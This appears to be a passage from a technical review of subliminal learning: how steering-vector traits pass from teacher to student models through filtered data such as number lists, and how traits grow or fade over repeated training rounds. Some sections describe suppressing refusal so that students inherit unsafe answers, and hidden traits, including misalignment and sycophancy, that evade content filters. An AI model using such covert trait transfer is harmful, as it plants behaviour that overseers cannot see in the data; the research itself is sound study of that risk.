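In Qwen, adding the student vector recovered only part of the preference, and removing it left some of the preference in place. Adding the teacher vector to the original model improved its prediction of the teacher's numbers only 32% as much as the prompt did. Blank and colleagues also chose layers and strengths separately for different tests, which made them more likely to find a vector that worked.

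### Vectors without a trait

The experiment closest to baking replaced the system prompt with a steering vector. Each steered teacher wrote 100,000 number sequences. Five of the vectors produced an obvious trait in ordinary text: happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean language, nature and conciseness. Two, for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, produced their trait less than 20% of the time. Others were random directions or directions picked at random from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features.

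Every student learned its teacher's vector, even when that vector was random. Within 1,000 training steps, the cosine between each student's shift and the vector exceeded 0.5, and the students became better at predicting their steered teachers' numbers. Their behaviour changed only when the vector could produce a trait. Students of randomly steered teachers therefore learned a direction without showing a trait, which is hard to explain if students copy only visible traits. Conciseness is weaker evidence than pirate speech, because a teacher steered towards conciseness may write shorter lists.

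Cosine similarity measures only direction, so a student's shift can point almost exactly along the steering vector and still be a small fraction as large as the teacher's. The distance the student shifts along the vector, or displacement, determines how strongly it behaves as if steered.

If the student learns the vector, a trait should transfer only when steering with its vector can produce that trait. Across 16 animals in Qwen, Blank and colleagues found that steering success correlated with the student's preference (ρ = 0.752). Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred.

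Two other studies give reasons not to treat this as a general rule. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, used the same Qwen model and got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs by training a rank-1 LoRA at a higher learning rate. However, they counted mentions of the animal in answers to everyday questions, whereas Blank and colleagues asked for a favourite animal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar correlation in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, but it disappeared once they accounted for how strongly the teacher held the preference. A trait that fails the steering test might therefore still transfer, since the failure may mean that the training settings are wrong for that trait or that the teacher barely has it.

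### Reading the vector out of the numbers

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, trained their steering vector instead of computing it from contrasting prompts. They started with a single vector near zero and adjusted it until adding it to nearly every layer made the model likely to give a chosen answer, such as "owl", to questions about its favourite animal. They also trained vectors for eight whole phrases, including "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They then had the steered model, the teacher, write random three-digit numbers, using the largest steering strength at which it could still do the task. They filtered out non-numerical responses and trained the student on 10,000 of the rest.

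This gave more reliable transfer than system prompts in all four models tested, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi families. Students named the chosen animal much more often. The phrases also became more probable, although students still rarely wrote them.

To locate the change inside the student, Morgulis and Hewitt also steered the teacher over different ranges of layers and measured how well the student's shift aligned with the vector at each layer. When they started steering at a later layer, the student's best-aligned layer was also later. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally shifted the student in the opposite direction. The alignment appeared whether the student was given questions about animals, number tasks or unrelated questions such as how to defrost a freezer.

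The researchers then tried to recover the vector from the numbers alone. They froze the original model and trained a single new vector, along with its strength and range of layers, to predict the steered teacher's numbers. For Qwen, the cosine between the recovered and original vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for animals and from 0.16 to 0.97 for phrases. Vectors trained on unsteered numbers had cosines near zero. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of the recovered vector's squared length lies along the original. When the researchers steered with the recovered vectors, GPT-4o could usually describe the hidden bias from the resulting text.

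The original vector was easier to recover because the new one had the same form, a single direction added equally across consecutive layers. Still, a filtered list of numbers can evidently identify a steering vector quite closely. Filtering out garbled or wrong answers, as an ordinary baking round does, would probably not remove that signal.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the signal in gradients. They ran the original Gemma 2B model on numbers from teachers steered towards different animals, and averaged the gradients that training on each dataset would produce. Each average gradient tended to align with the vector used to generate its dataset, but the model's average activations on the same numbers showed no sign of the animal. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The gradient result agrees with the algebra above, in which the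 vector appears in the direction that training pushes the model. Inspecting what the model represents while it reads the data may therefore miss the signal.

### Do students of prompted teachers learn a vector?

Hadley and Gultepe reached a different conclusion from Blank and colleagues. They trained some students on numbers generated by steered teachers and others on numbers generated by prompted teachers, using the same target animals. Both groups acquired the preference for those animals. In the students of steered teachers, training had added something very like the steering vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where the teacher had received it. The students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, even in Llama, where they named the target animal almost every time.

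Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Hadley and Gultepe compared both kinds of student with a vector computed from requests such as "Tell me about cats". Blank and colleagues compared theirs with the shift that the system prompt caused during number tasks. A student could match that shift without matching the vector computed from requests. Hadley and Gultepe also averaged over the response tokens, while Blank and colleagues measured at the marker that opens the model's turn.

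In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the effect of a student's LoRA depends on the tokens where it is active. Turning it on only at the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt preserved most of the student's preference, while turning it off only there removed most of it. Averaging over response tokens could therefore miss a change concentrated in the prompt.

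A second test by Hadley and Gultepe is harder to dismiss. They froze the model and trained a single vector at one layer on each dataset. The trained vector transferred the preference more strongly than a full LoRA did when the numbers came from steered teachers, but it did not transfer the preference reliably when they came from prompted teachers. Morgulis and Hewitt also report that their recovery method fails on prompted data.

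These results are consistent if a prompt acts only partly like a steering vector. A prompt changes activations at every layer and alters which tokens attend to which, so no constant vector reproduces all of its effects. Blank and colleagues found that a vector applied in the right place can still account for much of the preference. All three groups agree that when the teacher is steered with a constant vector, the student learns something close to that vector, and this narrower result is the important one for baking.

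### LoRA, optimisers and the amount of data

How reliably this happens depends on training choices, and the published claims conflict. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs LoRA and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to every parameter, whereas Adam shrinks the steps of parameters whose gradients are usually large. They argue that a few LoRA parameters with very large gradients dominate SGD's updates and obscure the weak signal along the vector. As evidence, they froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and trained the rest with a single learning rate, and the preference transferred without Adam.

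Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended on LoRA, but in their experiments SGD worked about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Transfer first rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, and it vanished under full fine-tuning. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer from steered teachers with SGD and with full fine-tuning. Their SGD runs used learning rates of 0.3 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for Adam.

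Feng and colleagues resolved much of this by tuning the learning rate separately at each rank. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for all ranks, which was too low for the smallest ones. With separate tuning, transfer declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 instead of rising and then falling. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

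With SGD, repeating data did not substitute for new data. In runs of 4,500 updates each, SGD transferred the preference from 100,000 different sequences but not from 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times. AdamW succeeded on the repeated set, so adaptive optimisers help when data is scarce.

| Study | Teacher's trait comes from | Plain SGD | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | System prompt | No transfer | No transfer |
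| Blank and colleagues | Steering vector | Not reported | Transfer, weaker than with LoRA |
| Nief and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer | No transfer |
| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steering vector | Transfer | Transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | System prompt | Transfer with enough data | Transfer with enough data |
| Feng and colleagues | Steering vector | Not reported | Transfer from 10,000 sequences |
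| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Transfer | Transfer |

So neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary. The kind of teacher also explains some of the conflicting results. When Feng and colleagues repeated the steered-teacher experiment, transfer was about equal at every LoRA rank. Full fine-tuning on only 10,000 sequences also worked, though less well for two of the three animals, but full fine-tuning on a prompted teacher's numbers at a similar scale barely transferred anything.

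Feng and colleagues suggest that low rank helps because it favours simple changes to the model. A penalty on large weights had the same effect. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student never named cats without the penalty but did so 78% of the time with it. The penalty also concentrated the update to each weight matrix into little more than one direction.

A simple change of this kind resembles steering. A rank-1 update to a matrix has the form baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so for an input z it adds

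b(aᵀz)

The direction b is fixed, and only the amount aᵀz depends on the input. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, the update is in effect a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. A student with more freedom can fit the same numbers in other ways, such as by memorising them if there are few enough.

The varying strength also means that a baked trait may depend on context. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training a rank-32 student on numbers from a teacher model biased toward wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Live steering has no such dependence unless the developer builds it in, so it is worth testing a baked student under system prompts absent from the training data.

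Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so the high transfer rates they report show what is possible more than what is typical. When they instead chose the learning rate that gave the best predictions of unseen numbers, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank, though preferences for cats and dolphins still did. In ordinary baking, the text also shows the trait openly, so a student can acquire the behaviour even under settings that transmit little of the hidden signal.

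### Why a shared base model matters

In the theorem, the student's step is ηJᵀJΔ because both models have the same matrix J. With different models, the step becomes ηJ_SᵀJ_TΔ, where J_S belongs to the student and J_T to the teacher. This step can point away from the teacher's change, even if the models have the same number of weights.

Steering a model with a cat vector changes which numbers it writes, even though cats have no general connection to particular numbers. The link seems to come from accidents of that model's weights. A student that starts with the same weights has the same link, so learning the numbers pushes it towards the same vector. If the student has different weights, it can learn the numbers without becoming more likely to write about cats.

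Hadley and Gultepe tested whether transfer relies on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine, by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. If it did, the noise should have weakened transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The experiment shows that accidental associations can transmit a trait, but it does not prove that they are the main way traits are transmitted in an unaltered model.

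Blank and colleagues found almost no transfer between different models. A Qwen2.5-7B student of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. When they trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same teacher's numbers, the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo failed in both directions.

Larger experiments show that a trait can transfer between models without a shared base. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while Qwen students of the same teacher did so in 57% to 80% of theirs.

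Tang and colleagues separated the effects of shared initial weights and shared data order, using versions of Pythia-160M that differ in one or both. Among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The rise was 6.0 points when they shared initial weights but had seen the data in a different order, and 0.8 points when they shared neither.

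Some of the signal that crosses between models may be fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies the teacher had used. Students with the same base model as the teacher kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Ordinary text can also contain clues that any model could use. Feng and colleagues examined a public dataset of answers from a teacher that preferred Catholicism. Others had already removed open references to it, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". After Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and applied a stricter filter, transfer to a rank-1 student fell by about half.

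A student trained on a steered teacher's text but built on a different base model should therefore learn mainly the visible behaviour. All five loops instead use a teacher and student descended from the same original model, though in loops A, C and E their weights differ at the start of every round after the first. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, a larger gap between their weights makes the training signal clearer at first but can reduce the share of the teacher's change that the student recovers.

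## How much of a trait survives one round, and what would that predict for many?

A student of a steered teacher learns roughly the direction of the steering vector, but the effect of repeated rounds also depends on how far the student moves in that direction. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a steered teacher's change in behaviour reached its students after one round. They left open whether the effect accumulates over several rounds. Simple algebra can extend a one-round figure to each of the five loops, but the result is only an illustration.

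### One round at five strengths

The trait in this experiment was a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests. Konig and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a refusal direction at five strengths and had the steered models answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They discarded repetitive or failed responses. For each model, they used rank-16 LoRA to train one student per strength on the steered answers and a control student on the unsteered model's answers.

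GPT-4.1 then judged how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful test requests. The transfer ratio divides the student's change by the teacher's:

(student of steered teacher − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

At a steering strength of −0.20, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 83% of the requests, up from 4% without steering. Its student gave unsafe answers to 41%, and the control student to 6%. The ratio of the student's increase to the teacher's is therefore (41 − 6)/(83 − 4), or 0.44. Subtracting the control student's rate removes the small effect that fine-tuning on harmless text has by itself.

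| Strength | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The fifth strength, −0.05, changed the teachers too little for the ratio to be meaningful. Qwen's ratio at that strength was 1.00, but this is just one percentage point divided by one percentage point.

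Qwen's ratio rises smoothly with strength, while Llama's stays near zero up to −0.15 and then jumps. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training resists the signal until the signal is strong enough. Morgulis and Hewitt similarly argue that the data in their own experiments carries enough signal, and that transfer is limited by whether fine-tuning shifts the activations far enough to overcome the student's existing tendencies.

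The main finding, that students absorbed a substantial part of the change, is fairly secure. At −0.25, the Qwen student's 95% confidence interval is 50% to 69%, far above the control student's. The individual ratios are much less certain because each comes from a single student, 100 test requests and one automated judge. For Llama, the ratio of 0.25 at −0.20 is a better estimate than the ratio at −0.25, where 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate.

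The experiment has two other weaknesses. The researchers trained no students on the outputs of teachers steered with random vectors, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the teacher in any direction. They also filtered out broken text but not signs of the trait. A teacher steered against refusal may add fewer warnings to harmless answers, and a student could learn this directly from the text. This second weakness undermines the claim that the transfer was subliminal, but it matters less for baking, where the data is meant to show the trait.

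### A ratio of behaviours is not a ratio of displacements

The transfer ratio compares percentages, which don't rise in proportion to steering strength. The Qwen teacher's rate climbs steeply between −0.10 and −0.15, then flattens as it approaches 100%. A student that absorbed half of the vector would therefore show less than half the teacher's rate at some strengths and more than half at others.

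One can instead use the teacher's own curve to estimate how much of the vector each student absorbed. The Qwen student trained at −0.25 gave unsafe answers to 60% of requests, almost the same as the teacher steered at −0.15, so it behaved as though it had absorbed 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, of the vector. Interpolating linearly between the teacher's measured points, and subtracting the control student's two-point rise, gives absorbed shares of 0.64, 0.67, 0.61 and 0.59 for strengths from −0.10 to −0.25. The behavioural ratio nearly doubles over this range while the implied share hardly changes, so the ratio's rise may come mostly from the shape of the teacher's curve.

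This reading could also explain most of Llama's threshold, even if every student absorbed the same share of the vector. Llama's students at −0.20 and −0.25 behave like teachers steered at about −0.12 and −0.13, which implies shares of 0.58 and 0.52. A student at −0.15 that absorbed half of the vector would behave like a teacher at −0.075. The Llama teacher gave few unsafe answers at that strength, since its rate was only 14% even at −0.10.

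This calculation assumes that a student's behaviour depends on displacement in the same way as a steered teacher's. Konig and colleagues didn't measure their students' activations, so the assumption is untested here. A direct test would have to measure the size of the shift as well as its direction. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) deliberately separates size from direction. It trains a single vector inside a frozen model to imitate a steered teacher, then rescales that vector to the length of the teacher's before testing for the trait. A good score shows that the direction is right, but the vector might have been far too short before rescaling.

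### A simple model of the five loops

Suppose that one number, x, describes a model completely. It is the model's displacement along the steering vector, in units of one full steering, so the original model is at 0 and the steered original is at 1. Suppose also that each round of training closes a fixed share t of the gap between the student's starting point and its teacher:

x_new = x_start + t(x_teacher − x_start)

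The starting displacement of the student and the displacement of the teacher then determine how each loop progresses. In the table, x is the displacement of the latest student and t is 0.4. The first teacher in every loop is the steered original model, at a displacement of 1, so the first student reaches 0.4.

| Loop | Student starts at | Teacher at | Next student | After rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Limit |
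|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steer once, restart | 0 | x | tx | 0.40, 0.16, 0.06 | 0 |
| B: steer once, continue | x | x | x | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: re-steer, restart | 0 | x + 1 | t(x + 1) | 0.40, 0.56, 0.62 | t/(1 − t), or 0.67 |
| D: re-steer, continue | x | x + 1 | x + t | 0.40, 0.80, 1.20 | None |
| E: fixed steered teacher | x | 1 | x + t(1 − x) | 0.40, 0.64, 0.78 | 1 |

In loop A, each student keeps 40% of its predecessor's displacement, so the trait fades geometrically from 1 in the steered teacher to 0.4 and then 0.16. Loop C loses the same proportion at every restart but adds the vector again, so the displacement x settles where the gain and loss balance. If t is the fraction kept, then x = t(x + 1), which gives x = t/(1 − t). Loop D keeps all earlier gains, so every round adds another 0.4. In loop E, the gap to the fixed teacher shrinks by 40% each round, so the student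 approaches the teacher without passing it.

The value of t matters most in loop C, where the students eventually become more displaced than the original steered teacher if t is above one half, but never become as displaced if it is below. Qwen's behavioural ratio of 0.44 at −0.20 would give a limit of 0.79 times the original teacher's displacement, whereas the share of about 0.6 implied by the teacher's curve would give 1.5 times. The same experiment can therefore lead to opposite predictions about whether the loop ever exceeds its first teacher, depending on which ratio is used for t.

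The model also gives a more precise reason to re-steer. With t at 0.4, producing a student at 1 in a single round would take a teacher steered at 2.5 units, which might ruin the text. In Loop D, the developer could instead steer by a quarter of a unit each round. The student would gain 0.1 per round and reach 1 after ten rounds, with the last teacher at only 1.15. Loop E uses an even weaker teacher, which stays at 1, and the student reaches 0.92 after five rounds. The rounds in Loop E amount to one long training run, and a low t only means that the developer stopped each round early.

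In practice, Loop D can't keep growing without limit. Its teacher is always one application of steering ahead of the student, so the teacher eventually reaches the displacements at which steered text breaks down. Loop C has a milder version of the same problem, because its teachers are at 1.67 when its students settle at 0.67.

The closest test of loop D used prompts instead of vectors. When Bhargava and colleagues gave a baked model the same prompt again, it often outperformed the original model with that prompt. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, it scored about 81%, compared with Meta's published 79.6%. They then re-baked continuously, updating the prompted teacher after every gradient step. In preliminary tests of instruction following, this raised accuracy by 15% to 40% over the original prompted model. These results support the prediction that a second push adds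 to the first, but benchmark accuracy can't show whether each push adds the same amount.

### Why a model's own samples barely move it

In loop B the student and teacher are the same model, so the rule above leaves x unchanged. A more general argument gives the same answer without assuming that one number describes the model. Let p(y) be the probability that the model assigns to a response y, and let it train on responses drawn with exactly those probabilities. The average direction in which training moves the weights is

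E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

where E is the average over sampled responses, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the sums run over all possible responses. The probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The earlier brevity example, in which the student stops after the first sentence with probability 0.4, shows the cancellation. Training on a sampled stop raises the score for stopping in proportion to 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. Training on any other choice lowers it in proportion to 0.4. Stops make up 40% of the samples and other choices 60%, so the average change is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

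Sampling error still changes the model. If 1,000 draws contain 415 stops instead of the expected 400, a student that fits them closely learns a probability of 0.415, and the next round starts from there. Nothing in the data corrects these errors, so they accumulate as random drift. Rare responses missing from the sample lose probability, which is one reason such chains lose variety.

Selection can move the model systematically. Let w(y) be 1 if a response passes a filter and 0 if it doesn't. The average gradient on the responses that pass is then proportional to

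E[w(y) ∇ log p(y)] = ∇ Σ w(y)p(y)

The sum on the right is the share of responses that pass, so training on filtered samples moves the model towards passing more often. If a correctness filter rejects answers that run past a length limit, the model's answers will tend to get shorter each round, even without a steering vector. Sampling that favours likely tokens is also a form of selection, because the training data no longer follows the model's own probabilities.

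In *How Machine Learning Models Amplify Bias During Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and weighted fitting in a simulation that used a simple probability distribution in place of a language model. In each generation, they fitted a new distribution to samples from the previous one. Ordinary fitting did not amplify bias over ten generations, but fitting weighted by a biased starting distribution did.

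The identity also helps explain a result from Roe and colleagues, whose chains amplified traits reliably only when they continued preference training from one round to the next. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one. The chosen responses came from the latest student and the rejected ones from the original model. At the first step of a continued round, the student's own responses contribute nothing on average. The rejected responses contribute

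−E[∇ log p(y)], averaged over the original model's responses, = ∇ D_KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where p₀ is the original model and p is the student. The first step therefore increases the student's divergence from the original, pushing it further in the ways it already differs. In a restart the new student begins as the original model, so the rejected responses are now the ones that cancel. What remains is ordinary imitation of the previous student, which gives it no reason to go beyond that student. The argument is exact only for the first step of each round, but it matches the pattern that Roe and colleagues found.

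### Where the simple model breaks down

Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to displacement. Suppose that each round of loop D moved Qwen by 0.4 of a full steering, with full steering set at −0.25. If students behaved like the steered teacher, the first round would bring them to −0.10 and an unsafe-answer rate of 23%, and the second to −0.20 and 83%. The third would add at most 17 points, because the rate can't exceed 100%. The unsafe-answer rate would therefore rise faster in the second round and then level off, even though displacement grew by the same amount each time.

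The share t also depends on the training method, as the wide gap Feng and colleagues found between rank-1 and full fine-tuning shows, and on how long training lasts. Blank and colleagues found no transfer of a preference for peacocks after two passes over the data, but after ten passes the student named peacocks about as often as a steered model did.

Even with a fixed method, t may change from round to round. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-round restart chain in which 55.6% of the first students' answers expressed the trait and 21.1% of the last students' answers did. If each round had kept 55.6% of the previous round's rate, less than 1% of the last students' answers would have expressed it. Loop A's geometric fall is therefore too steep for that chain, at least as a description of behaviour.

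A single number also leaves out what a student learns in other directions. When the cosine between the student's shift and the steering vector is 0.5, three-quarters of the shift's squared length is perpendicular to the vector. Over n rounds of loop D, the part along the vector grows in proportion to n. The remainder grows only in proportion to √n if it points in a new random direction each round, so the trait comes to dominate, but it grows as fast as the trait if every round repeats the same side effect. Published one-round cosines can't distinguish these cases because they don't show whether successive students would err in the same direction.

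For abilities, unlike preferences, what a student learns outside the vector can matter. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compared students that had learned a capability subliminally with steering vectors trained directly for the same task. On a numerical task, a single vector did about as well as the student on whole numbers like those used in training, but the student did substantially better on values between them. On a letter-counting task, the vector was less accurate than a student whose LoRA changed only the attention layers, which reached 59.8%. A developer who measured only movement along one vector would miss some of what those students had learned.

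In the model, a baked displacement of 1 also has the same effects as a steered displacement of 1. If that were true, the gradual version of loop D would only postpone the damage, because its final student would write as badly as the fully steered model. Lu and colleagues' student far outscored its steered teacher, which suggests that training can keep useful effects without the harmful ones. But the student only partly copied the teacher, so the result doesn't show what would happen as the displacement kept growing.

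### Chains of Bayesian learners

Cognitive scientists have studied a similar problem, in which people learn a language from earlier learners. They call this process iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses it for learners that follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of every possible language. It hears some utterances from the previous learner and updates these probabilities to form the posterior. It then adopts a language and produces utterances for the next learner.

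The result depends on how the learner adopts a language. If it picks at random according to the posterior, the chain converges to the prior, whatever language the first learner spoke. To see why, suppose that the languages in use already follow the prior P(h), where h is a language and d is the data a learner hears. The next learner adopts language h with probability

Σ P(h | d)P(d) = Σ P(d | h)P(h) = P(h)

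where both sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one language add up to 1. The prior therefore passes unchanged from one generation to the next. Any other starting point moves towards it, because the first learner's language enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner.

Griffiths and Kalish worked through an example with two languages, each with a single word that speakers use for some objects and not others. The first language has a prior probability of 0.6. The languages agree on half of the objects, and speakers make a mistake 5% of the time. Each learner observes one object and whether the speaker used the word for it.

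Suppose the first speaker certainly uses the first language. If each learner picks a language at random from the posterior, the probability that later learners speak the first language falls from 1 to 0.76, then 0.66, and settles at 0.6. Each generation keeps about 40% of the previous generation's distance from the prior, much like loop A with t = 0.4.

If every learner instead adopts the likeliest language, the chain exaggerates the prior. Whenever the object is one on which the languages agree, the learner has no evidence and always chooses the first language. A speaker of the second language therefore fails to pass it on with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.525. A speaker of the first language fails only when it makes a mistake about an informative object, which has probability 0.025. In the long run the first language has probability

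0.525/(0.525 + 0.025) ≈ 0.95

although the prior gave it only 0.6. The second language ends at about 0.05, far below its prior of 0.4. Any prior between 0.5 and 0.95 for the first language would produce the same result, so a slight preference is exaggerated as far as a strong one.

Loop A fits this theory best because every student restarts from the same original model. That model's tendencies act as the prior, and short and long answers correspond to the two languages. If training resembles sampling from the posterior, a trait steered in once should fade back to its original level. If training resembles choosing the most likely hypothesis, the trait could fall below that level, or end above it if the original model already favored the trait.

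It isn't clear which case describes fine-tuning. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent in neural networks can count as a way of finding the most likely hypothesis. But a language model can mix different kinds of answers, such as by writing short ones 40% of the time and long ones otherwise. Learners that average over hypotheses in this way produce the same chain of data as learners that pick one at random.

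Under this theory, a trait can last for many rounds. A learner that observed a hundred objects instead of one would almost always identify the speaker's language, so the chain would approach its limit much more slowly. For loop A, larger training sets should preserve a trait for more rounds. The result for shared priors doesn't apply to loops B, D and E, where students keep their predecessors' weights. Loop C applies the vector again in every round, so the first steering isn't the only influence opposing the prior.

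### From human languages to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the likeliest-hypothesis version to language models and added a filter. They proved that a long enough chain of such learners converges to a hypothesis with the highest prior probability among those the filter allows. In one of their tests that changed no weights, a model repeatedly extended a list of acronyms using its own earlier examples. More and more of the acronyms were common words, whatever the mix at the start. Selecting only uncommon examples for the next round limited this tendency.

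In their test that updated the model's weights, they studied response length. They trained Llama-2-7B by repeated DPO. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, a second language model ranked them for helpfulness, and training favoured the best response over the worst. Responses grew much longer than those of the starting model or of a model trained without this repeated sampling. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers limited the growth and the responses stayed helpful, but a stronger demand for brevity made them less helpful.

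The length test showed early on that bias can grow when a model trains on its own output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The judge may have favoured long responses, and selection alone would then have lengthened them. The proof also requires successive learners to share the same prior, but each update in the test started from the previous update's weights.

More recent work starts each generation from a fresh copy of the original model, which fits the theory better. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B this way for ten generations, each time on 50,000 passages from the previous generation's model. They measured how systematically the form of a sentence matched its meaning. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, a reversal that steady amplification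 of a bias would not predict. Keeping only the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest on comprehension tasks sustained the score, but keeping a random 70% did not.

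## Do traits grow, hold or fade when models train on their predecessors' outputs?

Under the displacement model, a baked trait fades with a restart (loop A), holds when the weights carry over (loop B) and grows when the weights carry over and re-steering is added (loop D). Experiments on chains of models can test the first two predictions. In most of these chains the trait does hold or fade, though it can survive restarts for much longer than predicted. The only experiment that comes close to testing the third prediction uses prompts instead of vectors.

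### Seven traits and a test for growth

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest set of chains. In each chain, the first model learned one of seven traits from a small set of examples. The traits were bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), lucky (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which came from examples of reckless financial advice. In one of those examples, a user asks what to do with a work bonus and is advised to put all of it into a single start-up.

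GPT-4o-mini read each model's answers to 12 questions and scored them from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The questions leave room for the trait without asking for it, such as when to start a new project. A chain counts as amplifying the trait if

s(Mⱼ) − s(M₀) ≥ 15 for at least one j ≥ 4

where s is the average trait score, M₀ is the first model with the trait and Mⱼ is the model j rounds later. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the judge's scores. Since scores stop at 100, a chain whose first model scores above 85 can't amplify by this definition, however far its activations move.

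### Fine-tuning on the predecessor's answers

Most of the chains on chat responses restarted from the original model, as in loop A. In each round, the latest model answered open-ended questions about work, health and other personal decisions, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers with rank-16 LoRA. The original was usually Qwen3-4B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Bliss in Qwen3-4B stayed roughly constant when each round used 250 or 1,000 answers. In longer chains with moderate amounts of data, it lasted at least 20 rounds if the first model had trained on enough examples. Under the displacement model with t = 0.4, it would fade much faster. For even half of a displacement to survive 20 restarts, each student would have to copy more than 96% of its teacher's displacement.

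The training data probably explains part of the difference. Konig and colleagues trained their students on answers to harmless requests, which barely reveal a weakened tendency to refuse. Roe and colleagues chose prompts that let many traits appear openly, so each student's training data contained plenty of direct evidence of the trait. The trait score can also stay high while the displacement falls if the first model's displacement was well past the point where the score levels off.

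Traits grew only in isolated settings, all of which used very little data. The lucky trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40 answers. When the first model trained on 26 examples, the trait faded instead and was near zero by the sixth round. Hopelessness rose the most. The original Qwen3-4B scored about 2 for it, and some chains reached between 83 and just over 99. Chains with slightly more or fewer examples fell back to the original level. Larger datasets made traits more stable but did not make them grow.

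### Rerunning the chains that grew

To test whether the growth was due to these settings or to chance, Roe and colleagues repeated them with new random seeds, ten times each. In half of the reruns they kept the first model and redid only the later rounds, and in the other half they retrained the first model too. With the same first model, the growth recurred in none of ten runs for one lucky chain and in five of ten for one sycophancy chain. The table shows how many runs amplified the trait across all the settings they reran.

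| Trait and loop | Same first model | Retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss, restart | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism, restart | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky, restart | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy, restart | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restart | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuation | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

For most traits, the original growth seems to be mostly luck. The researchers reran these settings because they had amplified the trait once, and some of many noisy chains will always rise by chance. Chance matters a lot when a model trains on 30 answers, because a few unusually strong ones can shift the whole dataset, and the next model starts from the shifted version.

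Hopelessness behaved differently, growing in more than half of the reruns that kept the first model, so something about those models made growth likely. Their later answers repeated apologies in loops. The trait may have kept rising because these loops are easy for the next student to learn.

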